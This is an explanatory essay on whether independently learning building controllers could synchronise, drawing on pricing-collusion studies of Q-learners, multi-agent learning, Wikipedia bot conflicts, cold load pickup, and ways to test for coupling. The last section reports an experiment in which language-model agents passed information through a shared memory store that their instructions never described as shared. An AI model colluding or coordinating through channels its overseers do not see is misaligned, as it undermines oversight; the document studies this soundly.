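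The timing of decisions also affects whether learners cooperate. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) gave two pricing Q-learners separate random clocks and varied how often both updated at the same moment. Learners without memory did not cooperate when simultaneous updates were rare. Learners that could respond to each other's current price cooperated whatever the timing. Learners that received only the other's average price since their own last update cooperated only when simultaneous updates were frequent.

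Controllers from different suppliers would often run on separate clocks, which should weaken spontaneous coupling between them. This protection may fail if both happen to act on the quarter-hour, or if both read the building's main meter, which gives each one current information about the other's actions.

### Larger groups, and hunting without teamwork

Most of this theory covers two learners, but a large building has dozens of controllers. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups of 2 to 288 agents to reach one shared goal on square grids. The grids ranged from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, with agents in about 3% to 50% of the cells. A run counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

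Success was common on small, sparse grids and fell towards zero as the grid grew or became more crowded. Between these extremes, on a 24 × 24 grid with 18 agents, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Yamaguchi attributes the failures around this boundary to "kernel drift", in which the results of an agent's actions keep changing as the other agents change their policies, so the agent's past experience goes out of date while the agent is still learning from it. In the most crowded grids, this drift weakened and noisy updates became the main obstacle.

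Part of the collapse comes from the measure of success, which requires every agent to arrive. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of arriving, two agents would both arrive about 90% of the time, but 256 agents would almost never all arrive. Yamaguchi also gave every grid the same limit of 1,500 training runs, although a larger grid takes longer to explore.

The agents were less independent than the paper's title implies, because they all used the same network and learned from the same pool of experience. The network could distinguish between agents only by their identification numbers. When Yamaguchi removed the numbers, the whole pattern of success, instability and collapse disappeared. The results therefore apply best to one supplier's network running in many rooms. They weakly suggest that two or three large machines are more likely to adapt to each other than a hundred room controllers.

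Agents that repeatedly act together may not be coordinating. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators to chase two prey on a small grid where either predator could catch prey alone. They used some Q-learners that learned separately and others that learned joint actions, and varied the agents' speed and stamina. They then compared the trained predators with random ones facing the same trained prey.

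On the 5 × 5 grid, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. But they approached the prey from opposite sides less often than random predators in 21 of the 24, and they gained from hunting together in only two. Those two gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move. Atif and colleagues suggest that each predator was simply chasing the nearest prey. If so, the predators met because they were following the same prey, which acted as a common driver.

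On an 8 × 8 grid, a programming detail made the predators' moves look linked. The larger grid left many actions untried, so several actions often had equal estimates. One version of the software broke these ties by picking the first action on its list, a move to the right. Predators using this version moved in related ways more than predators that broke ties at random, but neither kind coordinated. A battery and a charger that both default to the earliest of several equally cheap hours could also look coordinated in their logs when they are not.

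### What a building would need

Mutual adaptation needs rewards that depend on each other. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a plausible reward for one zone in a building with several:

reward = −(x − x*)² − βu²

where x is the zone's temperature, x* its target, u the control effort and β the weight on effort. A neighbour can affect this reward only by changing the zone's temperature or the effort needed to hold it. Through a closed wall that effect is small, though a shared air handler could make it much larger. If both rewards include the building's total load or its peak charge, the dependence is direct.

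Controllers must also keep learning after installation. A fixed policy can still react to a neighbour, as a thermostat does, but it cannot change how it reacts. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors (2022), who found that Q-learners trained outside the market in which they later operated did not sustain collusive prices. Separately trained building policies would presumably also start without any learned coordination and would have to develop it on site.

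Replacing an old estimate could take a long time. At the learning rate of 0.05 used in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, an old estimate loses half its weight after 13 or 14 updates. A learner that tries an action in only 5% of its decisions needs about 270 decisions to update that action's estimate that many times. A controller that acts every five minutes would make 270 decisions in less than a day, but one that picks a charging time once a night would need about nine months. By then the season would have changed and some of the cars might have gone. A room may take much longer than five minutes to respond, however, so the faster controller may credit the wrong action.

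The learning speeds must be comparable too. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, found that cooperation weakens when one Q-learner explores more than the other. The one that explores more learns sooner that defection is more profitable, and it gains while the other keeps cooperating. If only one learner explores, no cooperation develops. In a building, a battery policy that updates daily might adapt to a ventilation policy that its supplier retrains once a year. This could produce a lasting timing relation, but only the battery policy would have learned it during that year.

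Meeting these conditions would still not guarantee the outcome with neural networks, because Banchio and Mantegazza analysed learners that keep one estimate per action. A network can change its estimates for many actions at once, which might weaken or strengthen coupling. Pricing studies have found mixed results. Conjeaud notes that Hettich (2021) found collusion with deep Q-learning, and that it developed faster than with ordinary Q-learning. Conjeaud and colleagues cite Abada and co-authors (2024), whose more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learners without colluding.

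### Evidence from real buildings

No one appears to have published a case of learning controllers adapting to one another in a real building. The joint pattern in the Syracuse trial does not count, because one team had trained the policies together. Most research is done in simulation, even when it draws on real buildings. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, based its model on eight test houses in Morocco but trained and evaluated its controllers in a simulator. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that mutual adaptation doesn't happen, because very few buildings seem to have even two learning controllers.

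The closest field evidence comes from petrol stations. Douglas and colleagues cite a study by Assad and co-authors (2020) of German markets with two competitors, where prices rose once both used pricing algorithms. The rise alone does not show that the algorithms coupled spontaneously. Competitors can see each other's posted prices, so their algorithms may have responded directly to those.

The nearest result for buildings is a simulation by Kasnesis and colleagues. They gave each of 15 zones in a three-storey office its own agent, which learned a model of its zone and exchanged no messages with the others. The five zones on each floor shared a fan and a cooling coil. Each agent also received the metered load of the other two floors and avoided drawing power when that load was high. After the agents had learned for five simulated years, the researchers switched learning off and tested them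 on five other years of weather.

The building's peak averaged 88.3 kW, compared with 90.9 to 106.0 kW under six other controllers. The coincidence factor for the three floors was 0.929, compared with 0.936 to 0.994. On 5 August of the training year, the day of the annual peak under most of the controllers, the middle floor's load stayed at about 20 kW while the bottom floor's rose. Under a rule-based controller, the loads on all three floors had risen together.

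Mutual adaptation does not seem to be the main reason. In the training year, the peak was about 85 kW with live meter readings and about 93 kW when the researchers replaced the readings with a constant or the previous day's values. That change should not have affected a learned daily routine, so the agents must have been coupled through the meter, reacting to the current load.

The agents also had to differ in how much weight they gave to saving energy. With equal weights, the agents on a floor all responded to the meter at the same time, and the peak stayed at about 92 kW. Fixed random weights worked in only four of eight attempts, while weights that each agent adjusted to its own comfort worked every time.

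Agents with no load signal from the meters lowered the building's peak from 100.1 kW in their first year to 92.9 kW after several years, but the floors still peaked almost together, with a coincidence factor of 0.974. This suggests that learning about their own zones made the agents better controllers but did not lead them to stagger their loads. When agents with the load signal kept learning during a test in a hot climate that they had not met in training, the peak rose from 102.0 to 115.6 kW. Comfort also improved, so the higher peak may reflect extra cooling rather than a loss of coordination.

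## Why designers may not see it coming

A designer could fail to foresee synchronisation for three reasons. The joint behaviour of several controllers might be impossible to predict, however much information the designer had. Prediction might be possible but cost more than any supplier or building owner would pay. Or it might be cheap, but nobody does it because it is nobody's job. Words like "emergent" obscure the differences between these reasons, which matter because each calls for a different response. If prediction is impossible, only monitoring the finished building can help. If it is too expensive, engineers need better methods. If it is nobody's job, the owner needs to assign it to someone.

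The World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* compares groups of simple programs to the weather and calls them "intrinsically unpredictable". It argues that this unpredictability grows exponentially as more programs join. Its author had worked on a well-known study of Wikipedia's editing software.

Like the weather, a chaotic system of controllers may still have predictable overall patterns. Forecasters cannot give the temperature at noon three months ahead, but they know that January will be colder than July. An engineer sizing a cable needs the second kind of prediction, because the size of the peak matters more than when it arrives. Similarly, Banchio and Mantegazza's system of learners could be chaotic while the share of time the learners spent cooperating stayed close to the value given by a simple formula. Adding heaters can even make their total demand easier to predict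 if they run independently, because their fluctuations average out in a large group.

Some things do remain unpredictable, such as which zone takes the early slot in the heating game with a peak charge.

### Bots that undid each other's edits

The article's main evidence comes from bots that edit Wikipedia automatically. These bots followed written rules and did not learn, so they are closer to thermostats than to neural-network controllers.

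In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often bots reversed each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot reversed other bots 105 times on average, compared with an average of 3 for humans, although bots also made far more edits. Successive reversals typically came about a month apart, and some pairs of bots kept reversing each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the bots probably conflicted because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

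In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study and rejected its main conclusion. Both experienced Wikipedia editors, they looked up what the bots had been doing and found that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. For example, when human editors renamed an article and later restored the old name, bots updated the links each time, and the second update counted as a reversal of the first. About 94% of the 561,936 reversals were not followed by a reversal in return. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

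In one of the real conflicts, two bots reversed each other's edits a total of 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the article's title. FrescoBot shortened links of that form every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. Their developers had no real disagreement about the links, and the problem was easy to fix once an editor raised it.

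Anyone who had read both rules could have predicted this conflict without a computer, so it is better evidence that nobody had checked than that joint behaviour is unpredictable. Wikipedia did review bots. Its Bot Approvals Group must approve each bot for a specific task before it can edit articles, but a review of one bot's task can easily miss a problem that depends on another bot's rule.

People noticed a faster conflict much sooner. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored. The two reversed each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single page. Several editors complained, and the developer quickly disabled the bot. In a building, staff would probably notice two machines that reversed each other's actions every few minutes, but might overlook two that interfered with each other once a week.

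CyberBot II's edit notes also described each deletion as a rescued source, because they recorded the task the bot was programmed to do, not the result. If a building controller logs only its commands, its logs likewise won't show what those commands did.

### Six premises

The case that designers will miss synchronisation in buildings rests on six premises:

1. Suppliers test their controllers alone.
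2. Controllers that pass alone may still cause harm together.
3. Simulators hold the other controllers, or the price, fixed.
4. Some effects appear only above a certain number of devices.
5. Policies and firmware, the software built into a device, change after installation.
6. No one party owns the whole system or sees every design.

No one appears to have surveyed how suppliers test building controllers, so the evidence that they test each one alone comes from published research. In the simulations described earlier, a single team chose all the controllers. The hotel's cooling policy logs its commands without executing them, so its trial cannot show how it would affect other equipment. Commercial suppliers may test more thoroughly, but they would need software from other companies, some of them competitors, to test a real combination of controllers.

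Controllers that pass their tests separately can still be unsafe together. In the imaginary office at 10 p.m., the battery and the chargers would each pass a test against the 250 kW limit, but together they exceed it.

Whether testing each system separately can rule out an overload depends on the limits used in the tests. The office has 170 kW to spare at that hour. If the battery had to stay below 70 kW and the chargers below 100 kW, passing both tests would guarantee that together they did not overload the supply. Separate testing fails in the office because each supplier assumes its own system can use all the spare capacity.

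### What simulators leave out

Training a policy by trial and error in an occupied building could make people uncomfortable or damage equipment, so developers often train it in a simulator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) studied how such policies performed in a test building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The building had one zone, an air handler, solar panels and a battery. Every 15 minutes, the policy set the temperature and flow of the supply air and the battery's charging rate.

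In the simulator, equipment always did what the policy commanded, but the real battery often missed its setpoints. Over 24 hours, energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery as with a simulated one that followed every command exactly.

Two other assumptions failed. The researchers had expected errors in the supply fan's data to matter little because the fan normally used less than a tenth of the building's power. Yet when they trained a second policy on poorly calibrated fan data, its supply-air setpoints differed from the first policy's by an average of 3.9 °C. Changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, produced an average difference of 4.3 °C.

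The cost result comes from one day in one building, and Prakash and colleagues did not study interactions with other controllers. But a simulator that can misrepresent the battery it was built to model is unlikely to be right about a neighbouring controller whose design its developers have never seen. The result for random seeds implies that controllers from one supplier may behave less alike than their shared design suggests, which would weaken synchronisation. It also means that a test of one trained network is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

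A simulator can also miss synchronisation if it represents the rest of the building with a fixed record of its load. Suppose the charger supplier tests its policy against the office's load from last year, before the battery was installed. The record shows 80 kW at 10 p.m., so the policy passes every time. A newer record would include the battery's load and reveal the overload, but not how the battery's controller would react to the chargers.

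### Thresholds and updates

A small trial can miss an effect that appears only with many devices. On the winter night in Hirth's example, the 100 homes on one transformer have a background load of 78 kW in the cheapest hour, and their previous peak was 169 kW. Each battery adds 4 kW. A trial with five batteries would bring the load to only 98 kW, well below that peak. With 22 batteries the load would be 166 kW, and the 23rd would create a new peak. In the British car-charging data, the corresponding threshold was about 30% of homes.

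Thresholds like this are easy to predict from a small trial, because every battery adds the same amount. A threshold in coupling strength is harder to predict. Mehta and Meyn explain that below the critical coupling in the Kuramoto model, each oscillator's path is almost independent of the others. Timing data from a small trial could therefore look much like data from unlinked machines. To predict the threshold, an engineer would have to measure the link, for example by checking how much one display case's valve changes the pressure at the others.

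Not every harmful effect needs a crowd, since the office overloads its supply with just two systems.

Updates can also make a careful test out of date. If six suppliers each issue two updates a year on unrelated dates, the building has a new combination of software about once a month. A policy that keeps learning changes even more often. Retraining may matter as much as a new design, judging by the difference a random seed made in the Berkeley building.

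In August 2009, an update on Wikipedia reached only one of two programs. Editors had decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator told one bot, Cydebot, to move the articles to the new category, but forgot to change the page that directed another, RussBot. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely and soon fixed the problem. Both bots were following their current instructions, and no test of the old arrangement would have caught the conflict.

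### Divided ownership

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, analyses what changes when automated agents belong to different organisations. The report covers agents built on large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It does not claim to apply to other kinds of agent, such as narrow reinforcement learners, so applying it to building controllers is an inference. But its points about ownership depend little on how the agents work.

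The report divides deployments into three tiers: those where a single organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations agree to shared rules, and those where agents meet with no common authority. The office's battery and chargers take their commands from two suppliers' servers, and nothing in the example suggests that the suppliers have agreed any rules about timing. Yet the office looks like it belongs in the first tier because one company owns the building. Reid and colleagues count even separate teams within a business as organisations for this purpose, so a company could have the same problem if its facilities team bought the heating and its transport team bought the chargers.

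No organisation can evaluate the whole system in advance, because each lacks the others' designs and cannot simulate their controllers accurately. Investigating afterwards is also difficult, because each organisation keeps its own logs, and without shared records nobody can join them into one sequence of events. If the office's main breaker trips at 10 p.m., the battery supplier's and charger supplier's logs will each show a normal charge at the cheap rate, with no errors.

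Reid and colleagues describe how agents that respond to the same signal can all act at once without communicating. They warn that this synchronisation through a common driver can disrupt the environment the agents share.

Divided ownership better explains a failure to predict a peak than a failure to detect one. The office owner doesn't need to see any supplier's design to read the main meter, which would show the overload on the first night. Single ownership does not guarantee foresight either. The company that scheduled all the cars in the British charging trial had no information about the load on the local network. Someone needs both control of the devices and a reason to check their combined load.

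### The cost of testing every combination

Suppose the office has six controllers, and each could be running any of four software versions. The number of combinations is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁶ = 4,096

Testing each combination for one day in the real building would take more than 11 years. The result could also depend on the weather and on how many people were in the building. With ten kinds of weather and five patterns of occupancy, there would be 204,800 cases to test.

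Simulation makes this more manageable. At ten minutes per case, one processor would need almost four years, but a hundred would need two weeks. Reid and colleagues point out that groups of agents can behave differently each time they start from the same state, so each case needs several runs. Ten runs per case would take the hundred processors about 20 weeks. That is far too much computing for a single office, especially if an update arrives every month, but most of the runs are unnecessary.

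Symmetry removes the duplicates. If the six controllers are identical products in similar rooms, it matters how many run each version but not which ones. The number of different cases falls to:

9! / (6! × 3!) = 84

If only four of the six are interchangeable, the number is 560. Symmetry helps even more when an engineer needs only the total load. A hundred identical heaters, each either on or off, have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combined states but only 101 possible total loads. The reduction is smaller if position matters, as it does when heat passes between neighbouring rooms.

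Aggregate models describe the whole population at once. Mehta and Meyn replace the separate equations for N oscillators with one equation for the share of oscillators at each point in the cycle. The approximation improves as N grows. They start from the state in which the oscillators are spread evenly around the cycle, disturb it slightly and calculate whether the disturbance dies out. If it grows, the oscillators will not stay evenly spread.

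This method also works when each oscillator chooses its own actions. In one model, each oscillator tries to minimise the sum of two penalties, one for being out of step with the others and one for changing its own speed. When the penalty for changing speed is high, staying spread out is stable. As that penalty falls, the population may switch to running in step. An engineer can look for the switching point in the equations without simulating every oscillator. Mehta and Meyn warn that large populations of appliances might synchronise "without careful design", which implies that a careful designer could anticipate it.

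Six different machines are too few and too varied for an aggregate model, but an engineer can still calculate a bound, a limit that the load cannot exceed. If everything else in the office never draws more than its old peak of 220 kW, then whatever the battery and chargers do:

total load ≤ 220 + 100 + 132 = 452 kW

If the supply were 500 kW, this sum would rule out an overload for all 4,096 combinations, and for every later software version until someone changed the equipment. The actual supply is 250 kW, so the sum shows only that an overload is possible. Checking against a bound like this never misses an overload, but it can give false alarms, because the battery and the chargers may never run at full power during the daytime peak.

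Designers can usually predict peaks in demand without too much computing. Prediction is more likely to be impractical for a few controllers of different designs that keep learning from one another. Such a group has little symmetry to simplify the calculation and too few members to average over, and designers cannot tell from a bound on power whether two air handlers will end up competing for the same chiller. Simulating the controllers would also require each supplier's software, which may be harder to get than the computing time.

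### What engineers learned from power cuts

Electrical engineers have long known that separate devices can start to act together. Thermostats in different buildings are normally at different points in their cycles, so only some of the heaters are on at once. Engineers call this load diversity. A power cut removes it because every zone cools, and every thermostat then switches on its heating when the supply returns. Engineers call the resulting surge cold load pickup.

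The hundred 10 kW zones from the earlier example show how quickly this happens. At 0 °C outdoors, they normally draw about 510 kW. A zone takes 23.4 minutes to cool through its deadband, so after a ten-minute power cut about 43% of the heaters that had been off are ready to start. If the heaters that had been on still call for heat, the load returns at about 720 kW. After a 24-minute cut, every heater is ready and the load returns at 1,000 kW. After a two-hour cut, the load stays at 1,000 kW for about an hour and three-quarters, until the first zones reach 21 °C.

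This is consistent with experience on real networks. According to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020), outages as short as ten minutes can significantly increase demand. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) separates the surge into two phases. Starting motors and transformers draws a very high current for a few seconds, and then thermostats keep the load up for minutes to hours, at first at several times the normal level. *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up* (2016) reports that demand can exceed the network's normal peak and sometimes damages equipment. Utilities can limit the surge by reconnecting one section at a time.

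Predicting the surge does not require a model of every thermostat. Bruning (1979), in *Cold Load Pickup*, gave utilities a method for estimating its size and duration for any number of electrically heated homes. A common approximation holds the load at its undiversified level S_u until a time t₂, then lets it fall towards the normal level S_d:

load = S_d + (S_u − S_d) e^(−a(t − t₂))

where a sets how fast diversity returns. *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) describes an even simpler method that Oncor, a Texas utility, was testing. It predicted the ratio of the peak after an outage to the load before it from the length of the outage, the temperatures before and after, and the share of residential customers. Simple formulas like these ignore uncertainty, so their accuracy is limited, but a utility can plan with a rough figure.

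Thousands of thermostats that nobody designed to work together synchronise after a power outage, and engineers can estimate the result from a few numbers. This seriously weakens the claim that joint behaviour is impossible or impractical to predict.

The same history also shows how people can overlook such an effect. According to a technical paper on the website of Basler, an equipment manufacturer, the lasting surge from lost diversity "did not capture attention in the 1940s and 1950s". One reason was that substations had much more capacity than they needed. Controllers in a building with a large supply could likewise synchronise for years without causing trouble, until the owner added more car chargers. Cold load pickup is easier to anticipate than most synchronisation, because a power cut is obvious and the utility decides when to reconnect each section. By contrast, a tariff that drops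 at 10 p.m. can start many devices together every night without any sign of a problem.

### Who is looking

The evidence on prices also seems to weaken the case that designers may miss the problem. Most simulations of home batteries and car charging hold prices fixed. Without price feedback, they tend to predict too much synchronisation, so designers who relied on them would expect more trouble than they got.

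A fixed price is the right assumption for one building on a fixed tariff, but replacing the neighbouring controllers with an old load record usually hides synchronisation, because it removes the devices that would have acted at the same time. A supplier that makes both simplifications when testing one battery in one simulated building could find no peak, since the battery has nothing to synchronise with.

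The studies of fixed prices show that many people are looking for the problem, so the general claim that nobody looks is false. Hirth alone reviewed dozens of simulations, and utilities have studied lost diversity for decades. However, researchers and utilities study neighbourhoods and networks, and in an individual building it may be nobody's job to check the controllers together. This narrower claim is better supported than the other two.

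The evidence for this narrower claim is mostly indirect: how researchers test controllers, an analysis of a different kind of agent, and a few scripts on Wikipedia. A survey of suppliers and building owners could show that the claim is wrong. The office's owner, though, could do the check in a few minutes by adding the rated power of the battery and chargers to the recorded load at 10 p.m. Each of the two suppliers knows only its own part of that sum and has little reason to ask for the rest.

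## Testing for coordination before and after installation

Adding up rated power shows whether the battery and the chargers could overload the supply together, but not whether they respond to each other. An engineer who wants to change one needs to know how the other will react. Logs alone rarely show this, because controllers that follow the same weather or tariff can be as closely synchronised as controllers that affect each other.

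### Removing the weather from a correlation

Suppose an engineer compares the electricity use of two cooling controllers and finds a correlation of 0.8. Each controller's use also has a correlation of 0.85 with the outdoor temperature. The partial correlation estimates how much of the link between x and y would remain if a third quantity, z, stayed constant:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

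With z as the outdoor temperature, this gives:

(0.8 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Most of the original correlation therefore came from the weather. The remaining 0.28 might indicate coupling, but an imprecise thermometer could produce all of it. If the controllers shared only the weather, and each had a correlation of 0.894 with the true outdoor temperature, their correlation with each other would be 0.894², or 0.8. If the outdoor temperature had a standard deviation of 3 °C, a random sensor error of about 1 °C would lower the measured correlations with temperature to 0.85. Unmeasured sunshine or occupancy could also make the controllers appear coupled.

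Chance is also a plausible explanation for a partial correlation of 0.28 unless there are at least about 50 independent readings. Logging every 15 minutes gives 96 readings a day, but each closely resembles the one before, so a day's log may be equivalent to only a handful of independent readings.

Removing the effect of the wrong quantity can create a correlation. Suppose the battery's power and the chargers' power vary independently while the rest of the building's load stays constant. If the engineer removes the effect of the main meter reading, the partial correlation is −1, because at any given total, more power for the battery means less for the chargers. The engineer should therefore remove the effects of outside causes such as weather and price, but not those of readings that the controllers affect.

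A correlation of zero doesn't rule out coupling. If two chillers each run half the time and always stay a quarter of a cycle apart, their simultaneous readings are uncorrelated even though the chillers are locked together. An engineer would find the link only by comparing one chiller's record with a delayed copy of the other's.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, uses the order of events. It measures how much the recent past of controller X improves a prediction of controller Y's next state, beyond what Y's own past already provides. With one past step for each controller, the formula is:

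T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here y′ is Y's next state, y and x are the present states of Y and X, and the sum covers every combination of the three. The result is in bits.

Suppose that every quarter of an hour the battery either discharges or rests, at random, and the chargers run in the quarter-hour after each discharge. The battery's state then determines the chargers' next state, and the transfer entropy from the battery to the chargers is 1 bit. It is zero in the other direction, because the chargers' past doesn't help predict the battery. If the chargers follow the battery only 90% of the time, the transfer entropy from the battery to the chargers drops to 0.53 bits.

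The calculation can need a lot of data. Two states and one past step for each controller give only eight combinations, but five power levels and three past steps give 5⁷ = 78,125, more than twice the number of quarter-hours in a year.

Short records also produce positive values when no link exists, because chance patterns in past data always appear to improve predictions slightly. A week of quarter-hourly readings from two unrelated controllers would give about 0.09 bits if the calculation uses five power levels and one past step. Analysts check for this by repeating the calculation with mismatched records, such as the battery's Monday readings and the chargers' Tuesday readings. If the correct pairing gives no higher a value than the mismatched ones, chance or the daily timetable can explain the result.

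A common driver can also produce a false positive with this method. If the battery responds to a price drop immediately and the charger software checks the price 15 minutes later, the battery's log will predict the chargers' behaviour even though neither affects the other. Including the price in both predictions corrects this, but it adds combinations to estimate.

Transfer entropy can fall to zero when synchronisation is strong. If two chillers alternate with perfect regularity, each one's own past already predicts its next state, so the other's past adds no information in either direction. The method works best on controllers whose behaviour still varies from day to day.

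### Changing one controller and watching the rest

Suppose the battery and the chargers change power together every night at ten. An engineer can get a clearer answer about whether their controllers are coordinating by changing what one controller does and comparing how the others behave.

| Change to the battery | Chargers that only follow the tariff | Chargers that respond to the battery through the main meter |
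|---|---|---|
| Freeze it at zero power | Behave as before | Behave differently the same night |
| Set its clock an hour slow | Still change at ten | Also react at eleven, when the battery starts |
| Replay its actions from another night | Behave as before | React to the recorded actions |
| Swap in another supplier's controller | Behave as before | Adjust to the new controller's pattern |

Freezing a controller is the simplest test, but it also changes the building's average load. Shifting the battery controller's clock changes when the battery charges but not how much. This works if the battery uses a stored timetable. If it receives live prices, the engineer has to delay those too.

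Replaying the battery's recorded actions keeps its behaviour realistic but prevents it from responding to the chargers. If the joint pattern weakens during the replay, the battery's responses were probably helping to sustain it. Kasnesis and colleagues did something similar in their simulated office, replacing live meter readings with the previous day's values, and the peak rose. Swapping the controller shows whether the pattern depends on one supplier's policy, but a new controller differs in so many ways that the cause may remain unclear.

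The nightly peak also varies for other reasons, so the engineer should choose at random which nights to change. If the peak has a standard deviation of 25 kW, reliably detecting a 20 kW effect takes about 25 changed nights and 25 normal ones. Detecting a 10 kW effect takes about 100 of each. Learned coordination can take days to respond to a change, so a test for it needs changes that each last for weeks.

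These tests are easy to run on a battery but harder on equipment that people depend on. If an engineer freezes the ventilation in an occupied office, the air may become stale before the test produces a result.

### Searching for possible links

Before installation, an engineer can at least list the ways controllers might affect each other. Security researchers have built tools that do this for smart-home apps, small programs with rules such as "open the window if the room is too hot". IoTMon, which Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu presented in 2018, extracts the triggers and actions from a set of apps and looks for chains that link them through heat, light, smoke and other physical effects. For example, an app that turns on a heater could cause another app to open a window, although neither app's rules refer to the other.

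Such a search can produce many links that are too weak to matter. A lamp warms a room, but rarely enough to affect a thermostat. IoTSafe, a successor from 2021, therefore adds tests with real devices to find which possible interactions occur.

Possible links between controllers can be found from a list of each one's inputs and outputs, so this first step works even for a neural network, which has no written rule to extract. The battery changes the main meter reading, so it has a possible link to any controller that uses that reading. The hotel cooling policy's 21 inputs include room temperature, which links it to anything that heats the room. The list would also need to include tariffs and timetables, since a search for physical effects alone would miss signals that several controllers share. A simulation would be needed to measure how strongly a policy responds to each input, because the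 list would not show this.

### Simulating controllers together

In a simulator, an engineer can freeze, shift, replay or swap controllers without disturbing anyone. CityLearn, which many of the home-battery studies used, supports one agent for all buildings, a separate agent for each, or separate agents that share information. It then compares the combined load. It can also simulate random power cuts, so an engineer could use it to study how controllers restart together.

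The simulator is better suited to finding controllers that synchronise through a shared tariff than through heat passing between rooms. Nweye and colleagues represent each building as a single zone, so no heat can pass between rooms. Their heat pumps receive a power level instead of a setpoint, and buildings can draw unlimited power from the grid except during power cuts. They recommend the simulator for quick comparisons between algorithms and say it still needs validation in real districts.

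Results from one place may not apply elsewhere. Nweye and colleagues describe a test in which each home in three American neighbourhoods had its own learning controller for storage. The controllers cut the average daily peak by 8% in California and 42% in Texas, but in Vermont they did not learn to shift load between times of day.

*MuFlex* (Wu, Korolija and Tang, 2025) describes a platform for more detailed simulations. The platform runs physics-based models of several buildings on a common clock, and the models include individual zones, fans and dampers. Each model is a functional mock-up unit, a package that contains the model and the software needed to run it. At every step, the platform collects readings from all the models, passes them to the controller and sends the new settings back to the models.

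In one test, a single learning agent set temperatures in four simulated offices and cut their combined peak demand on a hot day by nearly 12%. Because one agent controlled all four offices, the test did not show how separately built controllers would interact. An engineer could adapt the simulation platform to study this by giving each zone's setpoint to a different controller. Each of the two small offices has five zones served by one air handler, which would be enough to study coupling through shared air.

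Simulating 50 buildings for 30 days took 632 seconds on a laptop. Training the agent took 40 hours, because it needed about 4,500 12-day runs of about 32 seconds each. Testing finished controllers together is therefore quick, but training them together in many different combinations could take a long time.

A simulator's limits on a controller's actions can also hide a problem. When the agent could choose any supply-air temperature from 10 to 15 °C, it sometimes jumped from one extreme to the other and back within two steps. Wu and colleagues limited each change to 0.5 °C, which is sensible if the real controller has the same limit. If only the simulator has it, the test could suppress the oscillation the engineer is looking for.

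Even a detailed joint simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not anticipate, such as a battery that misses its setpoints or staff who override a schedule. It can show that a combination of controllers can synchronise, but a simulation in which they don't is weaker evidence that they won't do so in the building.

### An experiment with a hidden shared channel

A recent experiment on language-model agents offers a good design for these tests. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents that each chose one action at a time. Each agent had a short arithmetic task and a store for saving notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four agents shared it.

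Two of the four tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and another had to add the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Barring a lucky guess, both could succeed only if information passed between them through the store.

The researchers tested nine models, usually in 50 runs each, and excluded some runs because of technical faults. These are the results from the first of two laboratories:

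| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both agents with linked tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
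| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved their half of the answer. When an agent listed the store's contents and found another agent's entry there, it almost always read that entry.

To test whether the store was responsible, the researchers removed it for two models. GPT-5 nano's joint successes fell from 15 of 49 runs to none, while Claude Sonnet 5 had none even with the store. But removing the store also changed the agents' instructions and available actions. In a follow-up, the researchers kept everything the same except that each agent's store was private. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in one laboratory and from 47 to none in the other. The agents saved their results just as often in private stores, which suggests that they had been keeping notes for themselves rather than writing for others.

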